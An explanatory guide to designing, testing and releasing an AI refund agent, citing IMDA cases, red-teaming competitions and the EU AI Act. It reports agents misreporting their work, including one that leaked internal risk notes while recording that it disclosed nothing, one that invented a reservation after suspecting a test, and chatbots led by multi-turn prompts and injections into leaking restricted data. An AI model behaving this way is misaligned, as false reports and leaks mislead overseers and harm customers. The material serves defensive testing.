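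The third is write staging, in which the agent's action goes into a pending queue and takes effect only when someone or something releases it. The shop could hold all refunds until the evening, and a clerk who noticed forty refunds for the same kettle at noon could cancel them before any money moved. The drawback is that every honest customer also waits until the evening. Staging needs a payment system that supports it, or an extra layer that the shop builds itself. Unlike approval, staging gives the shop time to cancel an action after the agent has submitted it. Safin and Balta point out that whether an action is reversible depends on the action and not on who authorised it, so a manager's signature doesn't make a refund any easier to get back.

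They apply these ideas to a public-sector organisation whose agent sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the right department. They class sending an email as reversible because a human recipient would notice a misdirected document, so they leave out staging. IMDA, however, counts emails to outside parties as hard to reverse. The two judgements are compatible because a colleague who receives the wrong file will usually send it back, while a customer who receives a stranger's address has no duty to do so. The shop should therefore follow IMDA.

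Permissions on tools are not enough if the agent can also run code, for instance to open the receipts that customers attach, because the code can reach whatever the computer it runs on can reach. IMDA advises running such agents in self-contained environments with limited access to data and networks. Anthropic has argued that the sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code, has to isolate both files and the network. If the sandbox protects only the files, a hijacked agent cannot damage the system, but it can send whatever it is able to read to an attacker's server. Blocking only the network is also insufficient, because the agent might alter a settings file or plant a script that another program, with network access, runs later.

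Even a sandbox that isolates both must have openings so that the agent's tools can work. For example, the refund agent's email tool can send data to the internet by design. A sandbox would therefore not stop the leak in step 5 above, but the restriction on the order tool would.

### Whose authority the agent acts on

Access controls only work if the systems an agent connects to can identify who is making each request. If the refund agent signs in with the customer service team's shared password, the payment provider's records cannot show whether the agent or an employee paid a particular refund. The shop also could not lock the agent out in an emergency without locking out the whole team.

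IMDA recommends that every agent have its own identity, which it can prove with a cryptographic key so that others can verify the identity but not forge it. Each identity should belong to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The organisation should keep all its agents' identities and permissions in a central register, partly to spot unused agents that still have access to systems such as the customer database.

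Permissions should last only for a set time or a single session, and the agent should not be able to pass them on. A thief can use a stolen credential only until it expires, so one that lasts for a single conversation is less dangerous than one that lasts a year. If the agent needs more than its normal permissions, it should have a defined way to request them, such as an approval gate.

Another IMDA rule is that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. This is less straightforward to apply to the refund agent, which draws on two people's authority at once. A customer is entitled to see only their own orders, so an agent answering that customer should see only those. The authority to pay refunds comes from the shop's head of payments, not the customer, and is subject to the £200 limit and the daily cap. A good record of a refund would show which customer asked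 and which limit covered the payment. If the shop gives the agent a single login that can read any order and pay any refund, a customer with a persuasive message can in effect use the head of payments' authority.

IMDA acknowledges that existing identity systems handle agents badly. Most fix permissions in advance, while agents need permissions that change with the task. Most are also designed for one individual per login, so they work poorly when an agent serves several people with different rights or starts other agents to help it. New standards are being developed. For example, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used format for connecting agents with tools, now supports OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets one service act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password. In the meantime, a shop with one agent can get most of the benefit by having its own software issue a new,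 short-lived credential for each conversation.

### Rules in the system and instructions in the prompt

IMDA prefers limits that the surrounding system enforces over limits written into the agent's instructions, especially for high-risk actions. The shop could skip most of this work by instructing the agent "Never refund more than £200", and the agent would probably obey nearly every time. To enforce limits through the system instead, access controls should block any tool the agent shouldn't use, and engineers should build any procedure it must follow into the workflow.

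An instruction in the prompt is only more text for the model to weigh against everything else it reads, including an attacker's text. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, IMDA warned that the agent may bypass or "forget" prompt-level rules. Such rules also vary with who writes them, so two teams in the same company can end up with different limits. A check in a payment tool, by contrast, compares two numbers and gives the same answer however the customer phrases the request. An engineer can test that check completely in an afternoon, which nobody can do with a prompt instruction.

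The payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, is the most thorough example in IMDA's framework. Each month it calculates salaries and compulsory contributions, checks expense claims, compares account details and pays employees. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential valid only for that month. The credential specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims, and a ceiling for the total bank transfer, equal to total base salaries plus a declared margin.

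Names, salaries and bank details stay inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the computer's hardware that other software cannot read. The agent sees only reference codes for employees and general reasons why a claim needs attention. Its requests to act go through the protected hardware, which checks them against the credential and blocks any outside the limits, whether the cause is faulty reasoning or an attack. The hardware also records each step, including blocked ones, in a log that nobody can alter.

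Under this design, the agent never sees salaries, so an attacker cannot talk it into revealing one. A payroll error would still go through if it stayed below the ceiling, such as an overpaid expense claim within the permitted category. The design also depends on the director setting the right limits each month. Terminal 3 sells this kind of privacy technology, so the case is partly a demonstration of its own product, and it includes no figures on how often the hardware blocked anything.

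The shop can copy part of the payroll design. Its agent could work with "order 4821, delivered, £38, paid by card" without the customer's address, and the email software could fill in the customer's name after the agent has chosen a template. But payroll is easier because its total is predictable to within a margin and its data arrives in structured fields. The shop's customers put their names, addresses and sometimes medical details into their complaints, which the agent has to read to do its job.

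Fixed rules are also limited because they can only test what software can measure. A payment tool can check the amount, the card and the age of the order, but not whether a photograph shows a cracked kettle or an email promises a replacement that the shop doesn't stock. IMDA accepts that model-based safeguards, in which a model judges the content, can be the most effective choice for risks like these that are hard to define in rules. It gives the example of harmful content, which takes too many forms to list.

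Cyber Sierra, a Singapore compliance company, uses both approaches in an agent that fills in security questionnaires for a financial institution. One model judges whether each answer addresses the question and is based on the evidence the agent found. A separate set of numerical measures scores qualities such as relevance. If an answer does not pass both checks within three attempts, the system stops the run. The company also noticed that the agent was citing expired documents, so it reorganised the documents so that the search would return only current ones, rather than telling the agent to check dates. Similarly, when the shop's refund policy changes, deleting the old policy from the agent's files is safer than asking the agent to ignore it.

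Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, goes further with its public chat agent, Howard. Employees vet outsiders' messages before Howard receives them, and Howard works from a separate data set instead of the company's full records. The company expects to drop the vetting as Howard improves. The separate data set is a stronger barrier than the instructions not to reveal secrets, since Howard can't disclose information it doesn't have. But other agents choose what goes into the data set, so it still depends on a model's judgement about what is safe to share. For less reliable limits like this, IMDA generally advises adding more monitoring or human review.

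### Why do this early, and what does it cost?

Most of these limits are built into the systems around the agent, which makes them hard to add later. For example, write staging requires a payment system with a pending state, and separate identities require every connected system to distinguish the agent from an employee. Engineers can change these systems before release, while nothing depends on them. Six months later, they would have to alter live payments and withdraw access that other processes may rely on.

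Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give a legal argument for acting early. They distinguish goal autonomy, which the user keeps by setting the aim, from solution autonomy, which the user hands over by letting the agent pick the means. Because the means can be unexpected, they argue that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective for managing risk. They also note that legal responsibility for a machine's failure usually depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions its owner took. If so, a written record of the limits the shop chose, and why, could matter in a dispute as well as in an audit.

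If, as they argue, nobody can foresee how an agent will pursue its goal, a risk score or threat model made in advance will miss things. This is a good reason to prefer limits that don't depend on foresight. A daily cap of £25,000 holds whether the agent overpays because of an attack, a misread policy or something no one has thought of. But these limits only restrict what the agent does, and some harm comes from what it fails to do. For example, an agent could wrongly turn down customers who write in a second language while staying within every limit in this section.

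Limiting an agent makes it less useful. Safin and Balta warn that an agent under too many constraints offers negligible practical benefit, though they give no measurements and their diagram of the trade-off is only a sketch. In IMDA's cases, people still do some of the work. At Dayos, engineers remain involved in 40% of tickets. Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of the bank OCBC, uses agents to read clients' tax and property documents and draft a memo on where their wealth came from. The agents cannot start work on their own or make any decision, and staff check both the extracted figures and the final memo. The bank still hopes for more consistent memos and less manual drafting, but it has given up the chance to save more work by letting the agents decide.

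The refund agent's limits would also slow down service for some customers. If the order tool works only for signed-in customers, people who bought as guests have to wait for an employee. If unscripted emails need approval, unusual questions take longer to answer. A manager who sees the queue growing will be tempted to loosen the limits, and sometimes that will be right. In Safin and Balta's document-sorting case, an expert at first approved every email. Once the classifier was accurate enough, the organisation sent only low-confidence cases to an expert.

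Limits can also make an agent more useful, because an organisation can more safely let a tightly limited agent work unsupervised. Safin and Balta see the central trade-off as one between power to act and autonomy, where less of the first can justify more of the second. The shop can pay small refunds within seconds, without an employee, only because the payment tool caps each refund and the daily total and sends the money to the original card.

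Some risk will remain after these measures, and IMDA asks organisations to decide explicitly whether they can tolerate it. For the shop, part of that risk is that a customer will claim a refund using a photograph of somebody else's broken kettle. The order is genuine, the amount is under the limit and the money goes to the right card, so none of the controls will stop the refund. The head of payments has to decide how many of these false claims the shop can afford to refund.

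## Testing before release and the decision to release

The limits that the shop set during design cap the cost of a bad refund, but the head of payments still doesn't know how many bad refunds to expect. The shop can find out by running the agent on practice cases before it deals with real customers. For some systems the law requires an assessment at this stage. Most organisations also have reason to test whether the agent works and whether its controls hold. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, called agent testing "nascent" in its account of an exercise with Singapore's institute and others.

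### What to test

IMDA suggests testing a single agent in four ways. For the refund agent, they might look like this:

- Task execution: the customer with the cracked kettle gets £38 back, and an email that confirms it.
- Policy compliance: the agent checks the delivery date before it pays, and asks an employee about anything over £200.
- Tool calling: the agent calls the right tools in the right order with the right inputs. If it reads five of the customer's old orders to refund one kettle, it fails here even though the payment is correct.
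- Robustness: when the payment provider doesn't answer, the agent doesn't pay twice.

Resistance to prompt injection needs separate tests, because somebody has to play the attacker. If a company runs several agents, IMDA also recommends testing them together, since they may compete with each other, or an attack on one may affect the rest. Suppose the shop also has a stock agent that stops ordering any product with many damage claims. Both agents could pass their own tests, but fake complaints to the refund agent could still take a popular kettle off sale. In a joint test, testers would send false claims to the refund agent and check what the stock agent orders.

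An agent can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes, tested three models on 12 routine tasks with no attacker involved. Each institute built its own test system and ran every task ten times per model, for a total of 720 runs. Each task had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some on whether the agent did the job correctly and others on whether it handled sensitive data safely.

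Agents met 74% to 94% of the correctness criteria and 80% to 100% of the safety criteria, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. But they met all the criteria in only 15% to 58% of runs. In one task, a customer asks about a late laptop delivery and keeps pressing for suppliers' names and prices, which the agent may not disclose. In Singapore's runs, two of the models handled the delivery query perfectly all ten times, but none of those runs was fully safe, which a company testing only for correct answers would have missed.

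A test can also make an agent look safer than it is, because an agent that never finds an order can't leak the address on it. Baek and colleagues therefore marked a safety criterion as "not applicable" if the agent never reached the step where it could have gone wrong. In one set of Korean runs, they marked 19% of one model's safety criteria this way.

### Why ordinary software tests fall short

An ordinary software test pairs an input with the one correct output. This works for the shop's payment tool, which must accept a request for £200 and reject one for £201, but not for the email to the kettle's owner, because hundreds of different emails would be acceptable. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever decides if an output is correct.

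Huo and colleagues point to techniques that partly avoid the problem by checking how outputs relate to one another. The shop's testers may not know the ideal email, but they know that the refund shouldn't change if the customer rewords the complaint or has a different surname. They can turn old complaints into hundreds of test pairs that differ only in wording or surname. They can also use this technique to detect unfair treatment by writing each claim once in fluent English and once in clumsy English, then counting how often the agent decides differently.

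The same complaint can also lead to a different plan and different tool calls on each run, so a test may pass once and fail later even though nobody has changed the agent. IMDA advises running each test many times, with small changes to the input where needed. This gives a failure rate instead of a single pass or fail.

Many failures are visible only in the trajectory. One of the 12 tasks that Baek and colleagues used was a refund request from a customer whom the company had privately marked as a critical risk. In one run, the agent correctly worked out that it had to pass the case to a supervisor without mentioning the mark, but then included the risk level and the internal notes in its message to the customer. It recorded that it had told the customer nothing about them, so a tester who read only that record would have passed the run.

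Agents also reported actions they had never taken. In a flight-booking task, an agent said it could see a payment confirmation while the browser still showed the payment form, and then added the unbooked flights to the user's calendar. The test for the refund agent therefore has to compare each refund email with the payment provider's record.

Testers often use another LLM to judge trajectories because there can be thousands to read. Baek and colleagues had people re-mark about a tenth of the runs, and these reviewers agreed with the LLM judge on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. A judge can apply a narrow, factual criterion such as "No API keys were disclosed in any email" more reliably than a broad one such as "No sensitive information was disclosed". Most disagreements were about interpretation. In one case, the judge credited an agent with protecting sensitive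 data in files the agent had never opened.

Agreement of 99.3% is good enough to compare two models, but not to find rare failures. If the judge gives one verdict on each of 3,000 runs and is wrong 0.7% of the time, it makes about 20 mistakes. An agent that fails once in a thousand runs would produce only about three real failures in those runs. The shop should use ordinary code wherever it can, for instance to compare amounts, and keep the LLM judge for the wording of emails. Employees can then read everything the judge marks as a failure and a sample of what it passes.

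The last difficulty is knowing when to stop testing. In ordinary software, engineers can measure coverage, such as the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. An agent's tests could run every line of the shop's code and still leave most of the model's possible behaviour untested. Huo and colleagues suggest measuring coverage of things like tool-use patterns, memory states and kinds of request, but no such measure has become standard. The shop can at least draw up its own grid of test cases. Six types of claim, four payment methods and three kinds of customer history make 72 combinations, and a manager can see which ones nobody has tested.

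### How much 300 clean runs prove

Testing single steps is a poor guide to how an agent performs on long tasks. A claim for a damaged order with many items, several photographs and some back-and-forth might take the refund agent 40 steps. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, only about 67% of such runs (0.99⁴⁰) are error-free, compared with 94% of six-step refunds. To raise that 67% to 99%, the agent could make only about one mistake in 4,000 steps. It is simpler to test complete runs and count how many fail.

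If the shop tests 300 complete runs and finds no failures, the true failure rate may still be above zero, but the shop can be 95% confident that it is below about 1%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. For any test with no failures, three divided by the number of runs approximates this 95% upper limit.

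Suppose also that ordinary code and employees deal with most of the shop's requests, and the agent pays 10,000 refunds a month. A clean test then leaves room for this many failures:

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

One failure in 300 runs raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, or 160 refunds a month. The shop would then need about 473 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring the limit back to 1%.

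Whether 100 failures a month is acceptable depends on the harm each one does. If the agent pays an average of £40 each time to someone who isn't entitled to it, the shop loses £4,000 a month, which may be less than it saves on wages. If the agent sends a stranger's address to 100 customers a month, the shop should not release the agent. Even 30,000 test runs without a failure would not rule out one such email a month. To prevent harms like this, the shop should rely on the restricted order tool instead of testing.

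The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the cases that the agent will meet. Both assumptions are often wrong. Suppose the 300 runs are ten runs each of 30 old complaints. If something in a complaint, such as payment by gift card, makes the agent fail, all ten runs of that complaint will probably fail. In the worst case the shop has only 30 independent tests, and the upper limit is nearly 10%, or about 950 refunds a month. The shop would do better to test 300 different complaints once each, and then repeat some of them to see how much the agent's behaviour varies.

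Customers' complaints also change over the year. Those from March are a poor sample of those in late December, when many come from people who received the kettle as a present and have no order number. Failures in operation can also cluster. An average of 100 a month might mean three or four a day, or none for weeks and then 100 in one afternoon because somebody uploaded an old refund policy. The daily cap on payments limits the loss in the second case, but more test runs would not have predicted when it would happen.

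### Two tests of real systems

City Developments Limited (CDL), a Singapore property company, has a multi-agent chatbot that answers managers' questions about the business. Each manager may see only some of the data, so CDL hired a consultancy, Knovel Engineering, to check whether the chatbot enforced those limits. According to IMDA, Knovel used seven user accounts and four domains of data, such as property and hospitality, which made 28 combinations. The testers logged in to restricted accounts and gradually led the conversation towards data the account wasn't allowed to see, such as a hotel's revenue. They then compared the answers with those that an authorised account received.

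The chatbot generally refused direct requests, and in a fresh conversation it also refused an indirect question about restricted data. But it complied when the testers asked the same question after several ordinary ones. A test with one question per conversation would have missed this fault, even if it had covered all 28 combinations. The shop could run a similar test by inventing two customers, signing in as one, and asking about the other's orders at the end of a long, friendly conversation.

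CDL fixed the problem, and Knovel repeated the tests. The restricted data was now safe, but the chatbot had started refusing to explain how it reached its answers, which it had previously done properly. A team that reruns only the failed test after a repair will miss this kind of damage. The whole exercise covered about 1,000 interactions and took Knovel about 240 hours and CDL about 50. That is a lot of work for a small company, but not for one whose agent handles confidential accounts.

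Google and three Singapore government agencies spent about four months from August 2025 testing agents that operate a computer through its screen. CSA's *AI Agents* (2026) describes three uses: checking government websites for faults, testing the safety of chatbots, and helping people apply for social assistance. In the website test, the testers planted faults such as inactive pages and filler text, and the agent identified them correctly. Planting faults gets around the oracle problem, because the testers know in advance what the agent should find. The shop could do the same by mixing claims with altered receipts into a batch of genuine ones.

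IMDA also reports some failures from the same project. The agent read the screen through screenshots and had trouble copying long chatbot replies accurately. In the social assistance test, it often put personal details on the form that the application didn't need. Its reasoning logs showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had received. Engineers can address either misunderstanding with a more specific instruction, but they need the logs as well as the finished form to write it. The testers also built a hostile chatbot, and in some instances the agent followed the chatbot's instruction to open an arbitrary web address. IMDA gives no rates for these failures, so a shop can use the account to decide what to test for but not to estimate how often its own agent will fail.

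### When attackers choose the cases

Red-teaming means having people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. The security company Gray Swan has run the largest public competitions of this kind for agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. They made about 1.8 million attempts. More than 60,000 of these led an agent to break its rules, for example by disclosing private data or making a forbidden payment, and every model failed repeatedly.

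Attacks in that competition succeeded in an average of 12.7% of sessions, but only about 3.4% of individual attempts. Attacks that reached the agent through outside material, such as a document or web page, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks that participants typed directly. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack. When the organisers later reused the best attacks on 19 models, most agents broke nearly all the tested rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

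*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up with newer models that covered only attacks through outside material. In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single attack, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. Participants could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which real attackers seldom do.

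The two competitions used different scenarios and definitions of success, so nobody can calculate from their results how much agents improved in between. The organisers plan to repeat the competition regularly with new scenarios and current models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a new model from the company Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026.

Results from 2026 still show a gap between direct attacks and attacks through outside content. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks on one version of GPT-5.6. Attacks through outside content succeeded in about 3% to 4% of tests on the three versions. *INFUSE* (2026), a set of standard tests from October, reports a much higher average across model families, with an LLM judge finding that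 19.6% of attacked runs had gone wrong. Under fixed rules, the figure was 15.4%, so changing only the judge shifted the result by about four percentage points. A shop should therefore be wary of a vendor who quotes a single success rate without describing the attacks and the judge.

A rate per attempt also understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from another Gray Swan test, which used especially strong attacks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. Some of the agent's defences evidently held however often the attackers tried, but attackers with a hundred attempts still usually succeeded.

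The rule of three doesn't apply to attackers either, because it assumes a random sample of future cases and attackers don't choose their messages at random. By that rule, 6,000 attempts without a success would put the success rate below 0.05%. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows prompt injection closely, considered a case with that many failed attempts and concluded that they didn't guarantee a more sophisticated attacker would fail. Willison still advises against releasing an agent if a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

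The shop can test what happens after an attack succeeds. Its engineers replace the model with a short program that makes every forbidden request in turn: another customer's order, a refund of £201, a payment to a new card, a refund after the daily cap. The tools must reject all of them. This test gives the same result every time and doesn't depend on how clever the testers are. Red-teaming is still useful for finding harmful requests that nobody thought to forbid.

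### Acceptance criteria and the release decision

Acceptance criteria are measurable conditions, set in advance, that an agent must meet before release. Huo and colleagues recommend criteria for correctness, safety and compliance, based on properties of trajectories or on results over many runs. Dehghantanha proposes some measures that a security team could use, including an unsafe action rate, a policy adherence rate and the time it takes to contain an incident. The thresholds depend on the business. These might suit the shop:

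| Subject | Test | The agent passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Task execution | 1,000 past claims on which two employees agreed | It reaches the same decision and amount in at least 97% |
| Policy compliance | 3,000 different claims, some needing approval | It never pays without a required approval |
| Honest reporting | The same 3,000 claims | Every email about a refund matches the payment provider's record |
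| Tool limits | A program in place of the model makes every forbidden request | The tools reject all of them |
| Robustness | 500 runs in which the payment provider stops responding | It never pays a customer twice |
| Equal treatment | 500 claims, each in fluent and in clumsy English | It decides at least 98% of pairs alike, and the rest don't mostly go against the clumsy version |
| Prompt injection | Two weeks of attacks by outside testers | No other customer's data gets out, and no payment breaks a limit |
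| Shutdown | An unannounced drill | The employee on duty stops all payments within five minutes |

The first threshold is below 100% because claims about damage involve judgement. The shop can set it by measuring how often experienced employees reverse each other's decisions. Stricter thresholds apply where a single failure would be serious or where ordinary code can prevent it. The shop should write down all the thresholds before the first test, because a team that has worked on an agent for six months will find reasons to accept a score like 94%.

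Suppose the agent passes everything except the robustness test, where it pays twice in two of the 500 runs. The engineers could tell the agent to check for an earlier payment, but a better repair is to make the payment tool reject a second refund for the same item. They then repeat all eight tests, because of what happened at CDL. This time the agent passes, and the head of payments signs a one-page record:

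- Decision: release to stage one only (employees pay, the agent drafts).
- Version: the exact model, instructions, tools and refund policy that the team tested.
- Results: all eight criteria met on the second attempt, with the first attempt attached.
- Known weaknesses: the agent disagreed with employees on 2.4% of past claims, mostly over unclear photographs, and the tests included few claims from gift recipients.
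- Fallback: if the agent has to stop, its claims go to the customer service queue, where four trained employees are available each day.
- Expiry: the approval ends after six months, or earlier if the model, a tool or the refund policy changes.

The fallback needs as much thought as the tests. Huo and colleagues want organisations to have a rollback procedure ready before they release an agent. Managers will hesitate to switch off the agent if the shop has already moved the four employees to other work, because customers would be left without refunds.

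The shop should also give the release decision to someone who will not suffer for delaying the launch. The head of payments is responsible for the money, which makes them a better choice than the manager of the agent project. The security team could have the right to object in writing, so that there is a record of any decision to overrule it.

### Releasing in stages

Even if the agent passes its tests, the shop doesn't have to give it all 10,000 refunds at once. In a staged rollout, an organisation first limits an agent to a few users, tools or systems, then widens its use as results come in. IMDA gives the example of GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services. GovTech introduced two coding agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, in October 2025, and added Claude Code in April 2026. Before the rollout, it tested for common failures and attacks and added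 controls against them.

In the first phase, GovTech let only its own developers use the agents, because training them was easier than training developers across the whole government. The agents could not connect to outside tools through MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to other systems. They could work only on systems that held less data and were not critical infrastructure. Meanwhile GovTech set up central logging and a procedure for approving outside tools, and had testers attack its new controls.

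The second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published its account in May 2026, extends the agents to developers in other agencies and then to outside contractors. Approved tools are introduced one at a time, starting with the design program Figma, and GovTech's own staff get each one first. This keeps a new tool from being introduced at the same time as a new group of users, which makes the cause easier to find if something goes wrong.

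The first phase also showed which safeguards were too cumbersome. The agents asked for permission so often that GovTech let developers run them in a sandbox, where the agents could carry out some commands without asking. GovTech also dropped a complicated set-up that developers had to complete before connecting to approved tools. Developers tend to look for ways round safeguards they find tiresome, so these changes may also have made the agents safer. IMDA's account doesn't give the number of incidents in the first phase or the results that would have stopped the second, so readers can't copy GovTech's criteria for moving between phases.

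The shop can't train its customers, but it can control how many claims the agent gets and how much it may pay. In stage one the agent drafts decisions on 500 claims and employees make the payments. In stage two it pays refunds of up to £50 on 1,000 claims a month, and employees check every one the next morning. After that it might handle 5,000 claims with the full £200 limit, and finally all 10,000.

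Stage two limits the damage and adds evidence. If the agent's true failure rate is 1%, the shop will have about ten wrong refunds to correct that month instead of 100. If employees check all 1,000 refunds and find no errors, the upper limit on the failure rate falls to about 0.3%, and the figure now comes from real customers. But refunds of up to £50 may be simpler than larger ones, so a month without errors at stage two doesn't justify skipping stage three.

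### What the tests miss

Testing an agent involves a trade-off between realism and safety. IMDA wants the test environment to resemble the real one as closely as possible, but warns against giving an agent access too early to tools that affect the outside world. Baek and colleagues mostly used local copies of real tools, filled with invented data and, as in a real office, plenty of irrelevant files. An LLM played the user, but it sometimes made things up and once confirmed a flight booking that didn't exist. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, it stopped playing the user and started offering to help the agent.

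Small differences in the test set-up can change the result a lot. The two institutes agreed on the tasks, models and criteria, but built their test systems separately. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the best model was fully correct and safe in 58% of runs on Singapore's system but only 35% on Korea's. A company with a pass mark of 50% would have released the agent based on Singapore's result and held it back based on Korea's. The shop should therefore treat a narrow pass as doubtful, and a vendor's test results as evidence more about the vendor's set-up than about the shop's.

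Agents may also notice that they are in a test and behave differently. Baek and colleagues saw this only in the flight-booking task. When a booking site wouldn't open, one agent concluded that it was in a test environment and invented a reservation. Such cases were rare, but the researchers could count only those in which the agent wrote down its suspicion, so they may have missed others. Real complaints with the names changed give an agent fewer clues that it is being tested than invented complaints do.

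No practical amount of testing can rule out rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 refunds will happen at the shop about once every ten months, and ruling it out with 95% confidence would take 300,000 test runs without a failure. The shop can tolerate one wrong refund, but the daily cap has to prevent any failure that could empty its account.

These gaps are a reason to test differently and to keep testing after release, but not to skip testing before release. IMDA describes testing before release as a baseline for what follows. Suppose the shop's agent turned down 9% of claims in tests, then 15% in its first week with real customers. Either the customers differ from those in the tests or the agent is behaving differently. Without the test results, the shop would not know that 15% was unusual.

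## What the law requires before an agent is put into use

The shop set its own acceptance criteria for the refund agent and could have set weaker ones. The law leaves less choice for some agents. Suppose the shop builds a second agent to help hire warehouse staff, which reads job applications, ranks the applicants and drafts rejection emails. The two agents are technically similar, since each has a language model, a database tool and an email tool. But under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the hiring agent will need documented risk management, a conformity assessment and an entry in a public database. The refund agent mainly has to tell customers that they are dealing with a machine.

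The Act can also apply to companies outside the EU, for instance when people in the EU use their systems' output. A British shop that sends refund decisions to customers in Dublin should assume that the Act covers it.

### Is the agent an AI system, and is it high-risk?

The Act doesn't define "agent". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, consider this deliberate, because a law about AI systems in general doesn't need a new definition for every new design. The Act defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence its surroundings. An agent meets every part of that definition. The European Commission agrees in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, although it describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". The few lines of ordinary code that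 refund unopened returns are probably not an AI system, because they only apply rules that a person wrote.

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is by being, or being a safety component of, a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The second is by having a use listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, access to credit, policing and border control. Annex III includes systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the hiring agent is high-risk. It has no entry for refunds. In a table of common agents, Nannini and colleagues also put a customer-service agent that processes refunds under the transparency rules, and a recruitment agent under the full set of high-risk duties.

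The European Commission's *AI Act* page says hiring is treated this way because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. That makes it hard to tell whether the system unfairly disadvantaged someone who applied for a job or a public benefit. Unlike a customer who doesn't get £38 back, a rejected applicant has little chance of noticing the mistake.

This ranking differs from the shop's own risk scores from the design stage. The refund agent can pay out £25,000 a day that the shop cannot easily recover, while the hiring agent may only produce a list. But the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and does not cover the shop's financial losses. The shop therefore still needs to run its own tests on an agent that is legally "not high-risk".

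Some systems are not classed as high-risk even though Annex III covers their use. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists the exceptions: systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, check for departures from earlier decision patterns, or prepare for an assessment. No exception applies if the system profiles people, which means that it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their likely performance at work, as it does when it ranks applicants.

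These variations show where the line probably falls:

| Agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decides refund claims | No | Annex III doesn't list this use |
| Decides refund claims and scores customers for likely fraud | No | The rule on profiling applies only to uses in Annex III |
| Decides which customers may pay in instalments | Yes | It evaluates whether people are creditworthy |
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Recruitment, with profiling |
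| Ranks job applicants, and a manager makes every decision | Yes | The purpose is still recruitment |
| Copies dates and qualifications from applications into a form | Probably not | A narrow procedural task, if it is separate from any ranking |

*EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of guidance that the Commission proposed in May 2026, explains that human involvement doesn't affect a system's classification, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The fifth row may therefore surprise a team that has added an approval gate to reduce the risk, though the gate may still make the agent safer.

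Splitting the work among several agents doesn't help much either. Suppose one agent extracts facts from applications, a second scores them and a third writes the emails. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the guidance treats such a combination as a single system if each part's output influences the decision. Freshfields, another law firm, describes a narrow exception for components that are genuinely separable, do only procedural or preparatory work and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose. The agent in the last row would qualify if its form went straight to a recruiter, but probably not if the form fed the ranking.

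Article 6(4), as published on Mishcon de Reya's website, requires a company that relies on an exception to write down its reasoning before release and register the system. Authorities can ask to see the assessment. The shop has no such duty for its refund agent, but a half-page note explaining why would still be worth keeping, since someone may later propose that the agent decide on instalments too.

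### Who counts as the provider?

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. Putting a system into service includes using it in-house, so if the shop builds the hiring agent for its own recruiters, it is both provider and deployer. If it buys the agent, the vendor is the provider and the shop has the shorter list of duties for deployers.

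Article 25 can change this. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out three ways in which a deployer or another company can take on a provider's duties:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk. Which modifications count as substantial is a question for the period after release.
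- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

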